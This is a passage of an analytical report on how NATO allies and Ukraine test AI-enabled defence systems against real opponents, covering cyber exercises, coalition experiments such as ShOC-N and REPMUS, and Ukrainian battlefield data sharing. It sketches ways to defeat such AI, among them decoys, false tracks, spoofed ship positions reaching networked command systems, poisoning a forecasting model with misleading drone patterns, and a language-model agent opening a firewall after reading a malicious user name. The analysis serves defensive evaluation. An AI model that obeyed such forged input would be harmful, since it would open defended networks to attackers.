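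This exercise produced the most careful public trial of a defending AI, although it dates from 2022. Researchers gave a prototype agent to three of six teams, chosen at random. Each team had to carry out a list of tasks, stop the others from doing the same, and monitor a simulated power grid. *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* describes how the researchers compared the teams' own reports and their systems' uptime. The trial mainly showed where the prototype needed work, including its automatic responses and its interaction with operators.

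Random assignment was the right method, but six teams are too few to prove much. There are 20 ways to choose three teams out of six, so even if the three teams with the agent had taken the top three places, there would be a one in 20 chance of that result with an agent that did nothing. Sixteen teams, as at Locked Shields, can be divided into two equal groups in 12,870 ways, so a trial of that size could detect a much smaller benefit. However, it would be hard to persuade eight national teams to compete without the agent.

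Cyber Coalition became more realistic in 2026, when its more than 1,800 participants practised defending digital systems in their own countries instead of invented ones, according to InternetUA's *НАТО провело в Естонії найбільші кібернавчання в історії Альянсу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report. The imaginary attackers targeted energy, aviation and railways in eastern Europe and the Balkans, using methods modelled on those of Russia's intelligence services. The summary doesn't mention AI among the systems attacked.

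In June, FDD's *AI Is Outpacing NATO's Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026) described another exercise, in which the attackers used AI as a weapon. For three days at JATEC, a joint NATO–Ukrainian centre in Bydgoszcz, Ukrainian specialists attacked the fictional country of Perantsa. They caused power cuts, flooding and a banking failure while spreading AI-generated messages to turn the public against its government. NATO's teams successfully defended the infrastructure in two of three scenarios. A German officer, Lieutenant Colonel Yvonne Rotter, thought the Ukrainians were faster, more creative and better at using AI. She also found that the ministries on NATO's side worked in parallel more than together.

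FDD, a Washington research institute, concludes that NATO should practise more for attacks of this kind. That seems reasonable, though a narrow win across three scenarios doesn't show how much AI helped the attackers. They might have done nearly as well with messages written by people, since the weakness Rotter noticed was in how the defenders coordinated.

### Do lessons from a simulated network carry over?

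Simulation lets a very mixed group of countries attack freely without showing one another flaws in their own networks. Ukraine defended Berylia in a joint team with Romania and Moldova, and Singapore shared first place with Germany in 2025. If the red team destroys Berylia's simulated power grid, the organisers restore it, and no enemy learns how to cut a real country's power.

An AI's success at Locked Shields may be a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. Dijk and colleagues point out that real attacks are subtler than those in exercises and draw on a wider range of strategies. Real attacks also tend to be slower. InternetUA cites a NATO official's estimate that the attackers who struck Polish energy and heating plants in December 2025 had begun preparing about nine months earlier. Performing well for two days at Locked Shields does not show that an AI would notice an intruder who does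 almost nothing for months.

It may also have learned to expect far too many attacks. With 500 attacks on each team over two ten-hour days, one would arrive every two or three minutes. In the data that Dijk and colleagues recorded at the 2024 Partners' Run, 372 of about 13,000 internet addresses belonged to the red team, or nearly 3 percent. A defender who suspects everybody does fairly well when attacks are this frequent. On a ministry's network, where weeks might pass without a serious attack, the same AI could overwhelm its operators with false alarms. Suricata, an ordinary intrusion detection program, raised many false alarms even in the exercise data, including when the red team was doing nothing.

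Some findings should carry over better than others because they depend less on the exact network. These include whether an agent shuts down a service that people need, whether its operators understand what it is doing, and whether a rule stops a language model from obeying a forged request. If one team's agent opened its firewall after reading a malicious user name, every country with a similar agent would have good reason to test its own against the same attack.

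A team's score is much less useful. Ungureanu told SecurityWeek that high scores don't directly represent a country's readiness, because teams change their members and goals from year to year and the exercise doesn't fully account for national infrastructure. Scores would be an even poorer measure of an AI that a team had used, since the points also reflect the work of the team's lawyers and press officers.

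### Who receives the results

CCDCOE publicly names the three best teams, at least for 2025. The detailed scores are in an official Final Exercise Report. Tammsoo used the 2024 report for his thesis but identified the teams he studied only by letters, such as F and H. It isn't publicly clear which governments and companies receive the report, although more than 100 industry partners contributed to the 2026 exercise.

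The recorded data is shared more freely. Dijk and colleagues released over 400 gigabytes of network traffic and more than six million log entries from the 2024 Partners' Run for anyone who wants to train or test a defending AI. This is level 2 sharing on the scale. An enemy can also download the data and learn which attacks were used to train or test such an AI.

Cyber Coalition's results are probably harder to obtain. NATO runs the exercise on a range in Tallinn that can handle information up to NATO Secret, and a scenario set in a real country could reveal something about that country's defences. Greater realism may therefore make the findings more useful but reduce the number of people who can see them.

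Locked Shields comes closest to level 3 of the scale, a joint attack on a nation's own AI, when a blue team connects its own agent to the range. The red team can then attack the agent and the organisers can see how it fails, so a country with a secret defensive AI has good reason not to use it in the exercise.

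## Do coalition experiments give AI systems a real opponent?

Allies also bring AI to large multinational experiments, where they test prototypes on a range or in a headquarters. Some of these events have a capable opponent, and at others AI is examined closely, but it is hard to find one that clearly combines the two. A Ukrainian-led force reportedly beat NATO ships at a naval experiment in Portugal, but the published accounts don't describe any attack on the ships' AI. At an American battle laboratory in Nevada, allied officers worked with AI that matches weapons to targets, but they faced a mostly simulated enemy.

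### How an experiment differs from an exercise or a test

The US Air Force runs experiments at the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis (ShOC-N), its battle laboratory in Nevada. In one, two groups using different software had to choose which weapon to use against which target, with one group serving as the control. The organisers compared the speed and quality of the groups' decisions and the groups' confidence in the result, according to DVIDS, the US military's news service.

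An exercise mainly trains people, so changing the equipment halfway through would disrupt it. A formal test checks equipment against a requirement written beforehand, and a product that fails may lose its maker a contract. In an experiment, even a failed prototype produces a useful result.

Many events mix all three. NATO's CWIX has "exploration", "experimentation", "examination" and "exercise" in its full name. Failure can also harm participants at an event that its organisers call an experiment. *Destroying 9 million drones a year* (Cazalet, 2026) quotes Admiral Pierre Vandier, head of Allied Command Transformation, as saying of FUSE, a NATO event in Latvia in October 2026, that "it's not a show". Vandier also said that start-ups no longer had to seek out investors afterwards, because "now they have them in the room". Having investors there helps the companies raise money, but it also gives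 them a good reason to avoid an attack that might embarrass them.

Five questions help to judge whether any such event amounts to adversarial testing:

1. Can the opponent adapt? The AI defenders in TTCP's CAGE simulations did far worse once researchers changed the scripted attacker, and people can change their plans during the event.
2. What does the opponent know about the system? If an attack fails, the system may be strong or the attacker may be ignorant.
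3. Does the opponent attack the AI as well as its links? Jamming a drone's radio doesn't show whether its detector can tell a tank from a lorry.
4. Do the organisers record failures, and who receives the record?
5. Does the opponent attack again after a repair?

The table applies four of them to the best-documented events. Little is public about what the opponents knew.

| Event | Opponent | Attack on the AI itself | Failures made public | Repeat after a repair |
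|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShOC-N Capstone 24B, December 2024 | Simulated forces | None described | Overloaded operators, no figures | More experiments planned |
| ShOC-N Capstone 2025 | "Realistic enemy reactions", source unclear | None described | Poor recommendations, not counted | Yes, but not under a described attack |
| Digital Backbone Experiment, 2025 | None described | None described | Trouble with rain and fog | None described |
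| Counter-drone exercise TIE 26, May 2026 | Target drones | None described | Criteria, no scores | A later exercise for systems that connect |
| REPMUS, 2025 and 2026 | A red force throughout | None described; jamming in 2025 | Defeats in 2025, through the press | None described |

### Simulated enemies at Nellis

ShOC-N held Capstone 24B from 2 to 12 December 2024. The experiment focused mainly on dynamic targeting, which means striking targets that nobody planned for in advance, such as a missile launcher that has just moved. According to Henley's Air Force account, *ShOC-N Capstone, Human-Machine Teaming experimentation to optimize the kill chain*, officers used two AI tools, Palantir's Maven Smart System and a program called Maverick, to follow the battle and assign aircraft and weapons.

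Accounts disagree about which countries took part. Henley names Britain and Canada, and a Canadian major led the combined tactical team. Defense One's *Canada, other allies play a key role in some military AI experiments* adds Australia, and AFCEA's *U.S. Shadow Operations Center Includes Five Eyes Nations in Automation Experimentation Exercise* lists all five countries. Australia and New Zealand had not yet connected their laboratories to the allied battle laboratories' shared network, so they may have sent people but no systems.

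The laboratory's modelling team generated the scenario and fed the tools simulated tracks, which mark the positions of friendly and enemy forces. Henley does not describe anyone playing the enemy and changing plans in response to the AI. The organisers wanted to assess speed, scale and accuracy, but Henley gives no figures for any of them.

Lieutenant Colonel Micah Graber, an Air Force official, told Defense One that even with the AI's help "some of the operators were a little overwhelmed". An enemy who learned this could use decoys to overwhelm them further, since each decoy would give the tools another target to process and an officer another recommendation to check.

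Capstone 2025 was a better experiment. Henley reports in *Capstone 2025* that the organisers used the same scenario, targets and flying orders every day and made conditions more complex over five days. Britain ran its own AI planning tool, Air Power 4.0, in parallel, and the organisers compared it directly with the American tools. Henley names Britain and Canada as the coalition participants, and DefenseScoop (2025) adds Australia and New Zealand.

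Early on, officers noticed that some of Maverick's targeting recommendations looked wrong. They changed its settings to tell it what to prioritise, and its recommendations improved. A red team needs this cycle of failure, repair and retest, although no red team caused the failure here. The improvement is hard to interpret because the officers had by then seen the same targets several times, and settings that suit one scenario may do badly in another. A control group that kept the old settings would have helped. The Air Force reported that the tools produced more than 300 plans for over 500 aircraft and other assets, but this count does not measure the quality of the plans.

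The tactical teams also faced bad weather, lost aircraft, air combat and "realistic enemy reactions". Henley doesn't specify whether a person chose those reactions after watching the tools work, which would make the enemy adaptive, or a program generated them, in which case the enemy may only have been unpredictable. A determined opponent would try to find out what the officers had told Maverick to prioritise, then put cheap decoys of that kind in front of it.

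The laboratory planned to send its report on the findings to "stakeholders", and the three that Henley names all belong to the US Air Force. Britain and Canada may also get the report, and the officers they sent saw at least some of the failures.

Project Convergence, which the US Army leads, hosts many experiments at once. About 4,000 people from the Five Eyes countries, France and Japan contributed to the 2024 edition, according to the Government of Canada's *DRDC participates in multinational experiment Project Convergence CAPSTONE 4*. Canada sent defence scientists and about 60 soldiers. Catherine Daigle, a Canadian project manager, valued working "at a scale unlike anything that could be possible nationally". The checklist has to be applied to each experiment separately. For example, no opponent is described for the AUKUS partners' drone trial at the 2024 edition.

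### Events built around connection

CWIX is the largest of these events and the furthest from adversarial testing. More than 4,000 people from 46 nations met in Bydgoszcz, Poland, for three weeks in June 2026, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026). They tested whether their command systems could exchange information. The main subjects included artificial intelligence, autonomous systems and the protection of shared networks, according to defence.hu (2026).

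The published measure is the number of tests, but sources give different totals. The Hungarian site lists close to 32,000 scheduled trials, while Polskie Radio's *NATO's largest interoperability exercise wraps up in Poland with 40,000 system tests* (2026) reports more than 40,000, on over 500 systems. The organisers may have added tests to the schedule, or the two sources may count tests differently. Neither total shows how many tests involved AI or how many failed.

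On these totals, if each test joins two systems, the average system took part in about 130 to 160 tests, or roughly nine to eleven every working day. That schedule leaves a team little time for an attack. *CWIX 2026. Interoperability That Delivers* (2026), published by the exercise's host, the NATO Joint Force Training Centre, states that "CWIX is not a demonstration – it is a working exercise", and the schedule is consistent with that.

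NATO's counter-drone exercise, TIE 26, took place in the Netherlands from 11 to 22 May 2026. About 300 people and 40 companies from 11 NATO members, Ukraine and Australia took part, according to NCIA's *Allies and industry test the latest counter-drone technology during NATO exercise* (2026). They brought more than 60 sensors, interceptors and similar systems, and 40 command programs.

NCIA judged the systems on how steadily they tracked a drone, how well they identified it, how well the sensors worked with the command software, and whether the whole chain could stop the drone. Identification is the criterion closest to AI. The targets were "representative" drones in a controlled setting, which is the right way to compare products fairly. But this setup does not show how well a system would identify a drone if the pilot had studied the system and flew the drone like a bird to fool it.

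Airwayz (2026), a participant that sells command software, announced a certificate for connecting to 15 "edge" nodes, which are mostly sensors, and 31 "fusion" nodes, which combine their data. This is useful to a buyer, but false data could enter through any of those 46 connections, and the certificate doesn't cover how the software would handle it.

Failures in counter-drone work sometimes become public. Ruitenberg (2026), in *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses*, reported misses as well as hits and quoted an officer who thought drones were "a couple of steps ahead" of the defences.

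The Digital Backbone Experiment (DiBaX), also held in Latvia, tests whether mobile and satellite networks can connect different armies' equipment. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Improving Interoperability across Domains through Advanced Communications* (2025) reports that more than 300 technical participants came in 2025, including four Ukrainian officers. Teams tried AI for identifying targets and flew drones across the border from Estonia. The experiment ended with a simulated operation against drones, followed by bomb disposal, according to LMT Defence's *NATO DiBaX Tests AI-Unmanned Systems Interoperability* (2025).

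The organisers wanted the connections to hold in "contested" conditions, a term that normally implies an enemy, but neither of these two accounts describes anyone jamming the network or trying to fool the AI. The director, Warren Low, called the weather a "real challenge" in BB.LV's *In Adazi, a large-scale NATO experiment* (2025). Rain ran off equipment designed to move but caused problems when the teams put that equipment on tripods. It is useful to find such a failure before a war, but an enemy, unlike rain, would target the sensor whose loss did the most damage.

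### A red force planned from the start

REPMUS, an annual experiment with uncrewed vessels and aircraft off Portugal, is the clear exception. Swedish and Ukrainian boats played the opposing side, or red team, in 2024, according to Dee's *REPMUS 2024*. In 2025 Ukraine's navy led the red team, and its staff coordinated the team's planning and command, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence. Defense News (2025) reported that the red team had 61 drones, 57 uncrewed boats and one ground vehicle, and Janes reported that umpires judged the outcomes.

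Red reportedly won all five scenarios, which included protecting a port and escorting a convoy. The results became public six months later through a German newspaper, the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung. Kovalchuk (2026), in *How Ukraine "sank" NATO frigate with drones during military exercises*, relays its report that the red team, which also had American, British and Spanish units, "sank" at least one frigate. (The headline of Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has no large warships. It just sank NATO frigate in drills* (2026) makes it five times, but its text also has "at least one".)

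The scoring may have favoured the attackers. According to razomua.media's *Ukraine led scenarios at REPMUS*, a ship counted as sunk once an attacker had locked on to it and recorded the lock. If so, the frigate got no credit for boats its guns might have destroyed in the last kilometre. The article is a fairly weak source for an important detail.

The 2026 edition was larger in some respects, with more than 3,700 participants, 300 uncrewed systems and representatives of 36 navies, according to NATO (2026). Nordic and Baltic countries ran the red force with Ukraine throughout. In one scenario, more than 60 uncrewed boats and aircraft attacked a Portuguese frigate, which had up to 30 uncrewed escorts. The aircraft's only role was to find the frigate and guide the boats towards it. *REPMUS 26* (2026), an article in the defence magazine Warsight, notes that the outcome was not discussed at the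 time.

This red force does well on the first two questions. Its members are human, some with recent experience of sinking warships, and they know some of the equipment because the Portuguese lend it to the Ukrainians and teach them to use it. But the published results concern ships and tactics. A crew steering an uncrewed boat by remote control can win or lose without testing any AI, and the descriptions don't distinguish such boats from those that navigated themselves.

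REPMUS would also be a good place to attack the software. In 2026 its organisers linked nine command systems into one network, which also took in the public signals that merchant ships broadcast to report their positions. Anyone with a suitable transmitter can broadcast a false position, and because all nine systems received the same feed, one false report could reach all of them. A red force could invent a merchant ship, or give an attacking boat a real merchant ship's identity, and test whether any of the systems detected the deception.

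### Should allies connect systems before attacking them?

Most organisers want to connect systems first. According to Cazalet, Lieutenant General Marcus Annibale of Allied Command Transformation described the order of work at FUSE as "sense, connect, understand, decide, and act". NCIA lets companies move from TIE 26 to a more operational exercise, Baltic Trust, only if their systems work with the others. ShOC-N planned a "building block approach" for its 2025 experiments, in which each result becomes the baseline for the next experiment.

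There is a sound technical reason for this. If a drone's position fails to appear on an ally's screen during jamming, the jammer may have blocked the message, or the two systems may never have been able to exchange it. Engineers can't tell which unless they have already seen the link work. Jamming also affects every team on the same frequency, including those testing something else.

REPMUS has had to balance the two aims. In 2025 it held its jamming trials between 5 and 6 p.m. each day, according to Defense News. The newspaper doesn't explain why, but the timetable would have left the other teams undisturbed for the rest of the day. An hour is enough to see whether a drone loses its link, but it may be too short for the drone's engineers to change something and try again. Crews that know when the jamming will start can also prepare for it in a way they couldn't in a war.

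Even with a strong red force, the organisers had other priorities. "The question is not who is winning," the Portuguese captain Valter de Bulha Almeida told reporters, adding that he was more interested in developing tactics. That is reasonable, since a navy can learn a lot from a defeat without publishing the score, but someone would still need to fix any weakness it exposed and try again. According to Shephard's *Can Portugal solve NATO’s uncrewed systems development challenge?*, NATO lacks a way to turn more than a decade of such experiments into something the whole alliance can use.

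Connecting systems before attacking them becomes a problem when organisers keep postponing the attack to the next event. DiBaX was in its fifth year in Latvia in 2026, when nearly 100 companies from more than 20 countries took part, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Ādažos un Sēlijā norisinās līdz šim vērienīgākais NATO jauno tehnoloģiju eksperiments* (2026). Each edition brings new equipment to connect, so the organisers will never begin the attacks if they wait for all the connections to work.

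ShOC-N could probably add an opponent most easily. It already repeats one scenario for five days. On a sixth day, a small red team could insert false tracks into the same scenario, without any jamming, and the organisers could compare the results with those from the earlier days. They could also feed the same false tracks to the British and American tools to see whether a deception that works on one works on the other.

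The case for waiting is weakest where AI makes the connection itself. NATO used FUSE to explore AI that links different command systems into a common picture, which could be quicker than waiting for committees to agree on standards, according to Shephard's *NATO looks for answers to overcome standards hurdles and improve procurement*. Attacking the link then partly means attacking the AI. If the AI misreads a grid reference, or a forged message causes it to relabel a column of tanks as friendly, every headquarters that shares the picture receives the error.

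## What have allies learned from Ukraine about defeating AI-enabled systems?

Coalition experiments tend not to include attacks until the systems work together. In Ukraine the enemy attacks without waiting for that, so allies look to the war for evidence that their own trials can't supply. Ukraine now helps them a good deal, mainly by sharing images for training AI and having military units try out foreign equipment. Much less is public about how AI-enabled weapons fail there, and no ally is publicly known to have rewritten a test because of such a failure.

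### What a war supplies that a trial lacks

A red team at a trial stops after a few weeks, but a Russian unit that keeps losing vehicles to a new drone will continue to look for a countermeasure, which Ukrainian engineers then have to respond to. When the UK government announced a data-sharing deal in June 2025, it wrote that drone technology evolves every six weeks on average. It didn't explain the basis for this figure, but even at half that pace, a drone that passed its tests in January would be two rounds of changes behind by July.

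The war also produces far more engagements than any test range could. According to a headline on the Ukrainian defence ministry's website, the country's battle-management system, DELTA, records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit a day. So many engagements can make estimates of a success rate much more precise. If 900 of 2,000 jammed missions succeed, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way, compared with about 20 points if 9 of 20 succeed. That precision is useful only if the missions were similar, and commanders have no reason to make them so.

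Soldiers who rely on a drone also have little reason to overstate how well it works, and they will stop using one that keeps missing. A company at a trial, by contrast, may want to impress investors.

The drawback of battlefield evidence is that it lacks a control group. A brigade may give its newest drones to its best crews and fly them on clear days. If those drones hit more often than the old ones, the cause might be the AI, the crews or the weather.

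### What the AI does and how an enemy can counter it

In *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine describes two common uses of AI on drones. In one, an operator chooses a target and the drone steers itself through the last part of its flight. In the other, the drone goes to an assigned area, finds a target on its own and acts according to its mission.

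Steering by camera is useful because jamming often cuts a drone's radio link near the target. Before that happens, the operator marks a vehicle on the screen. On-board software then finds the vehicle in each new picture and steers the drone to keep it centred. Other software replaces satellite navigation, for example by comparing the ground below with stored images.

In each case, the AI makes the drone depend less on a signal and more on images from its camera. The table shows the options this leaves, in principle, for an enemy trying to stop it.

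| Task of the AI | Signal the drone no longer needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Steering to a chosen target | The operator's radio link | Smoke hides the target, or the software switches to a similar object |
| Recognising targets | The video link to a human observer | Nets break up a vehicle's outline, or a decoy looks like a real one |
| Navigating | Satellite signals | Fog, darkness or snow hides landmarks, or the ground has changed |

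Russia and Ukraine both use jamming, decoys, smoke and nets, but most of these were used against human observers long before AI. A drone strike on a wooden gun therefore doesn't prove that the decoy fooled a model, because a human pilot might have made the same mistake. A useful check is to show people the recorded video. If they easily spot a gun that the detector missed, the model is probably at fault.

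Ukrainian and British announcements about this AI don't mention printed patches or other attacks built against a particular model. Such attacks may happen unannounced, or ordinary concealment may work well enough that neither side needs them.

### What does the 70 percent figure count?

The ministry has published one success rate. It says its detection system analyses more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and "detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time", but it doesn't explain how it calculated that figure.

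It is hard to know how many targets there were. People may have marked the targets in a sample of video and then compared their marks with the system's. Suppose 1,000 vehicles are in view, people spot 800 of them, and the system finds 560 of those 800 and no others. The system scores 70 percent against the human count but has found only 56 percent of the vehicles. The score leaves out the best-hidden vehicles, which a red team would care about most.

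The figure also covers video that reached DELTA, so the radio link was presumably working. It isn't a hit rate, and it doesn't measure how well a small on-board program steers a drone after the link is lost. The ministry also didn't publish the false-alarm rate, so an army can't tell how many decoys the system reports as tanks.

The figure is still more realistic than a laboratory score because the Russians in those videos were trying not to be seen. An ally could learn more from the same data if the ministry gave separate figures for vehicles in the open, under nets and behind smoke.

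### How the evidence reaches allies

In 2024, NATO and Ukraine agreed on a roadmap for cooperation on innovation. They followed it in November 2025 with UNITE-Brave NATO, a funding programme worth up to €50 million. Evidence from the war now reaches allies through several channels, under quite different terms.

| Route | What passes | Who receives it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| JATEC | Lessons, exercises, jointly built AI models | NATO bodies, members' experts and Ukraine's forces | Full terms are not public |
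| "Test in Ukraine" | A trial with a Ukrainian unit, and its report | The foreign maker | The maker supplies its product free |
| Research agreements | Technology to study, including Russia's | Research institutes, some of them foreign | The institute pays |
| UNITE-Brave NATO | Grants and a trial in Ukraine | Teams of Ukrainian and allied companies | Confidentiality statements, compulsory testing |
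| "Brave 1 International" | Grants, a trial and its report | Companies and the foreign partner | An agreement between Ukraine's innovation fund and the partner |
| Avengers Labs | Battlefield images for training and testing AI | Approved companies and partner countries | No downloading |

### Lessons through JATEC and in person

JATEC, the Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre in Bydgoszcz, hosted the June exercise in which Ukrainians attacked a fictional country. Its staff come from NATO and Ukraine. In October 2026 it presented two AI models that Allied Command Transformation and Ukraine's armed forces had built together, according to h.ua's *JATEC представив розроблені спільно з НАТО ШІ-моделі для ЗСУ* (2026).

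Model No. 13 predicts where the enemy will use drones near the front, based on past attacks, the weather and the current situation. Its forecasts cover drone types, areas and time windows, as Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine-NATO AI built to forecast Russia’s front-line drone attacks*. The model has passed trials on real data and is ready to be integrated into the army's systems. Model No. 32 drafts artillery plans, discards those that supplies, ballistics or danger zones rule out, and ranks the rest. Ukrainian users now have a prototype of Model No. 32 to test.

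Real data is a good start, but data from past attacks can't show how Russian crews would react to a model's forecasts. If they noticed that interceptors were always waiting, they could change their routes. They could also poison the model without hacking it, by flying cheap drones in a misleading pattern until the model learned it. A red team could test for both by playing the Russian side against the model for several weeks, free to change tactics along the way.

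JATEC also seems to be the "jointly staffed body" behind a NATO contest on attacking airfields. *Ukrainian AI targeting module placed third among 60-plus entries in NATO contest* (Mukhina, 2026) reports the result, which suggests that judges rated the module highly but doesn't measure how it would cope with decoy aircraft on a runway.

Ukrainians share other lessons in person. In September 2026 Ukrainian soldiers briefed Polish and German officers on drones, electronic warfare and intelligence, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *NATO officers learn from Ukraine’s combat experience in unmanned systems* (2026). Two months later Oksana Ferchuk, Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, presented ten lessons and challenges at a NATO event in İzmir (Felstead, 2026, *Ukrainian Minister delivers lessons learned the hard way*). Conversation is fast and can include things that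 nobody would write down. But an officer who hears that a drone "struggles with smoke" still has to find out which drone, what kind of smoke and how often.

### Testing foreign equipment with Ukrainian units

"Test in Ukraine" is the foreign-product scheme of Brave1, the Ukrainian government's programme for defence start-ups. Ukraine's Cabinet of Ministers (2026) set out its terms in Resolution No. 829. A foreign maker sends its product to a military unit for free, provides instructions and any basic training, and is responsible for clearing up what is left afterwards. Ukraine's ordinary rules for testing weapons don't apply, presumably because they would take too long.

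The unit then writes a report on the product, the maker's claims, the results and how Ukraine's forces might use the product. The maker's staff may help to record the results, complete the technical parts and judge whether the product met the claims. This is practical because a unit at the front may have no engineer to spare, but it lets the maker help assess its own product. If the test takes place in combat or an active combat zone, the report may leave out the claims, the results or both, so reports on the most realistic tests can contain the least information.

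Copies go to the unit, the military's innovation body, the state innovation fund and the manufacturer. The resolution lists no allied government as a recipient, so a British ministry that wanted to know how a British drone had failed might have to ask the manufacturer.

The resolution gives foreign partners more access under "Brave 1 International", a type of grant contest that the fund runs with a foreign government or its representative. Tests in Ukraine are compulsory, and the foreign partner gets its own copy of each report.

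It also allows research agreements on any technology that could serve defence, including that of "the aggressor state". The institute may analyse the design and software, reverse-engineer the item and test it. A captured Russian drone with its software intact could be more useful to a red team than many hours of video, because it might give white-box access to an enemy's detector. Allied scientists could then find out which of their own vehicles the detector recognises. It isn't publicly clear whether any allied institute has signed such an agreement.

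UNITE-Brave NATO sends its winners through "Test in Ukraine" too. The first contest, in July 2026, covered ways to stop drones and improve air defence, according to InternetUA's *Brave1 та НАТО виділяють до 1 млн євро на спільні оборонні розробки* (2026). A Ukrainian company had to partner with one from a NATO country, and Brave1 and NATO could together give each team up to €1 million. The paperwork included non-disclosure statements, which may reassure companies about their designs but could also make it harder to warn a third country that has bought the same product.

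### Ukraine's terms for sharing data

In March 2026 Ukraine's government decided to let partners train AI on battlefield data without direct access to the sensitive databases (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026, *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data*). The data includes millions of frames from tens of thousands of flights, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI on real battlefield data* (2026). Partners use a platform called Avengers Labs, where images are labelled to show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Companies sign a licence, and the ministry checks that they have no ties to Russia and aren't under sanctions.

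Germany made a deal with Ukraine in April 2026 for data from DELTA and other systems (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). Britain followed in August and is usually called the first foreign partner because Ukraine had shared data before, but had not let a foreign country use the system it trains its own AI on (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). Denmark signed a letter of intent in November (Singsit, 2026, *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*).

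Up to 12 British companies may train and test models on the platform. Ukraine removes identifying details, releases the data after a delay and keeps it inside a secure environment. The delay protects soldiers who are still fighting, but it means a tester may be working on a countermeasure the enemy has already replaced. Ukraine hasn't published how long the delay is, but three months would be about two of the British government's six-week steps.

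Because the data can't leave Ukraine's system, developers have to run their models there. A start-up with a new detector may accept this, but a defence ministry with a secret one might not, because it would be running the model on another country's system and the published terms leave it unclear whether Ukraine could inspect it. The safeguard that makes Ukraine willing to share its data may therefore exclude the detectors that most need testing.

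Britain wants companies to use the platform especially for technology that works when communications are poor or satellite navigation is unavailable. A defence source told Janes that Britain was also considering using the data for "decision support and target identification" (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*). The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* describes two early projects, neither of which tests how to defeat AI: buried fibre-optic cables that detect intruders at British bases, and low-power chips for future drones.

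Ukraine plans to merge Avengers Labs with the Brave1 Dataroom, where more than 130 companies have built over 1,000 models for intercepting aerial targets, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей*. Partners would get wider access to data and to tools for checking models. A disguise that hides a Shahed attack drone from one of these models might also hide it from others trained on the same pictures. With a thousand models in one place, Ukraine and its partners could measure how often that happens, which the Norwegian and Dutch experiments on transferability had too few models to do.

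### Why battlefield evidence can mislead

Drone video can overstate how often drones succeed, because many that fail stop transmitting first. Suppose an army launches 100 drones. Operators receive video to the end from 50 of them and see 40 hits. They lose the picture early on the other 50, 10 of which still hit a target. The success rate is 80 percent among the drones with complete video but only 50 percent overall.

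This problem is worst for AI guidance, which takes over when the radio link fails. The operator's recording stops when the AI starts to steer, and any recording on board is usually destroyed with the drone. A second drone watching from a distance can show whether the first one hit, but not how its software classified what the camera saw. There may therefore be plenty of battlefield data on how AI detects targets in video, but little on how it behaves without an operator.

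Sellers have their own reasons to be selective, since the claim "used in Ukraine" helps sell a product even if the unit that tried it sent it back. RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform*, citing the defence ministry, reports that three developments tested on Avengers Labs are already in successful use at the front, but it doesn't give the number that failed.

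Ukraine is also selling its data, and as a country at war it has every reason to hide weaknesses in drones it still flies. Teige (2026), in *Danish Military Joins Ukraine’s AI Lab*, points out that Kyiv decides whether foreign forces pay to learn from its images. Britain offered access to its universities, researchers and technology companies in return. Public documents don't specify the data rights or commercial terms for the Dataroom, which runs on software from the American company Palantir (EconoTimes, *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software*).

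Allies can probably still use Ukrainian experience to choose which kinds of attack to include in a test, but they shouldn't expect old success rates to hold. A software update may stop a decoy from fooling a system, though smoke thick enough to block a camera will still block it next year.

### What must someone record before a failure can become a test?

Suppose a drone is steering itself towards a lorry at dusk and flies past it. Smoke may have hidden the lorry, the software may have locked on to a shed, or a damaged propeller may have pulled the drone off course. To find out which, a test team in another country would need to know:

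- the exact version of the software and the camera it used
- the light, the weather, and the drone's speed and distance from the lorry
- what the enemy did, where and when
- the pictures the drone took and what the software made of them
- how the same drone performed without the countermeasure
- how many drones flew in similar conditions, including those that vanished

The team could then replay the pictures through the same software and change one condition at a time. If taking the smoke out removed the fault, the team could try real smoke on a range, repair the software and repeat the test. It would need many repeats, because if smoke makes the software lose its target one time in ten, there is a 35 percent chance that ten flights will show no fault.

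The "Test in Ukraine" report must give the period of the test and, if established, a description of the technology, which may include its software. The resolution doesn't require the software version, the enemy's countermeasures or the number of attempts. A good unit might record these anyway, and secret reports may contain more detail.

### Has any ally changed a test?

The closest public example of allies learning from Ukraine how to defeat AI-enabled systems is REPMUS, where Ukraine joined the red force and changed the opponent that other participants faced. But no published account links any part of the trial to an AI system that had failed in Ukraine.

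NATO's new counter-drone marketplace could provide another. NATO launched it on 5 November 2026 to speed up purchases (NATO, 2026). InternetUA's *НАТО відібрало 16 систем для боротьби з безпілотниками* (2026) reports that NATO's agency NCIA chose 16 systems from five companies, some already in use in Ukraine, and set aside €3.1 million for further tests. That is about €190,000 per system. The contracts run for 18 months, or 13 of those six-week steps, so a single round of tests at the start would soon be out of date. NATO plans to refresh the list regularly. It isn't publicly clear whether the tests will copy attacks seen in Ukraine.

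Some observers think the alliance is adapting too slowly overall. In *NATO – Stop Training for Yesterday's Wars*, Kliszewicz (2026) argues that Western military training still relies on assumptions that the war has made obsolete. Training and testing are different, but they often share ranges, scenarios and opposing forces. Allies may also have changed classified tests without saying so, because announcing a new test could reveal the weakness that prompted it.

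An ally that wanted better records could ask for them through a "Brave 1 International" contest. The foreign partner chairs the council that agrees the contest's conditions, including how Ukrainian units will test the entries. A clause requiring units to record the software version, the countermeasures and the number of lost drones would be easy to add, although the unit at the front would have to do the extra work.

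## Which test centres and ranges can allies share?

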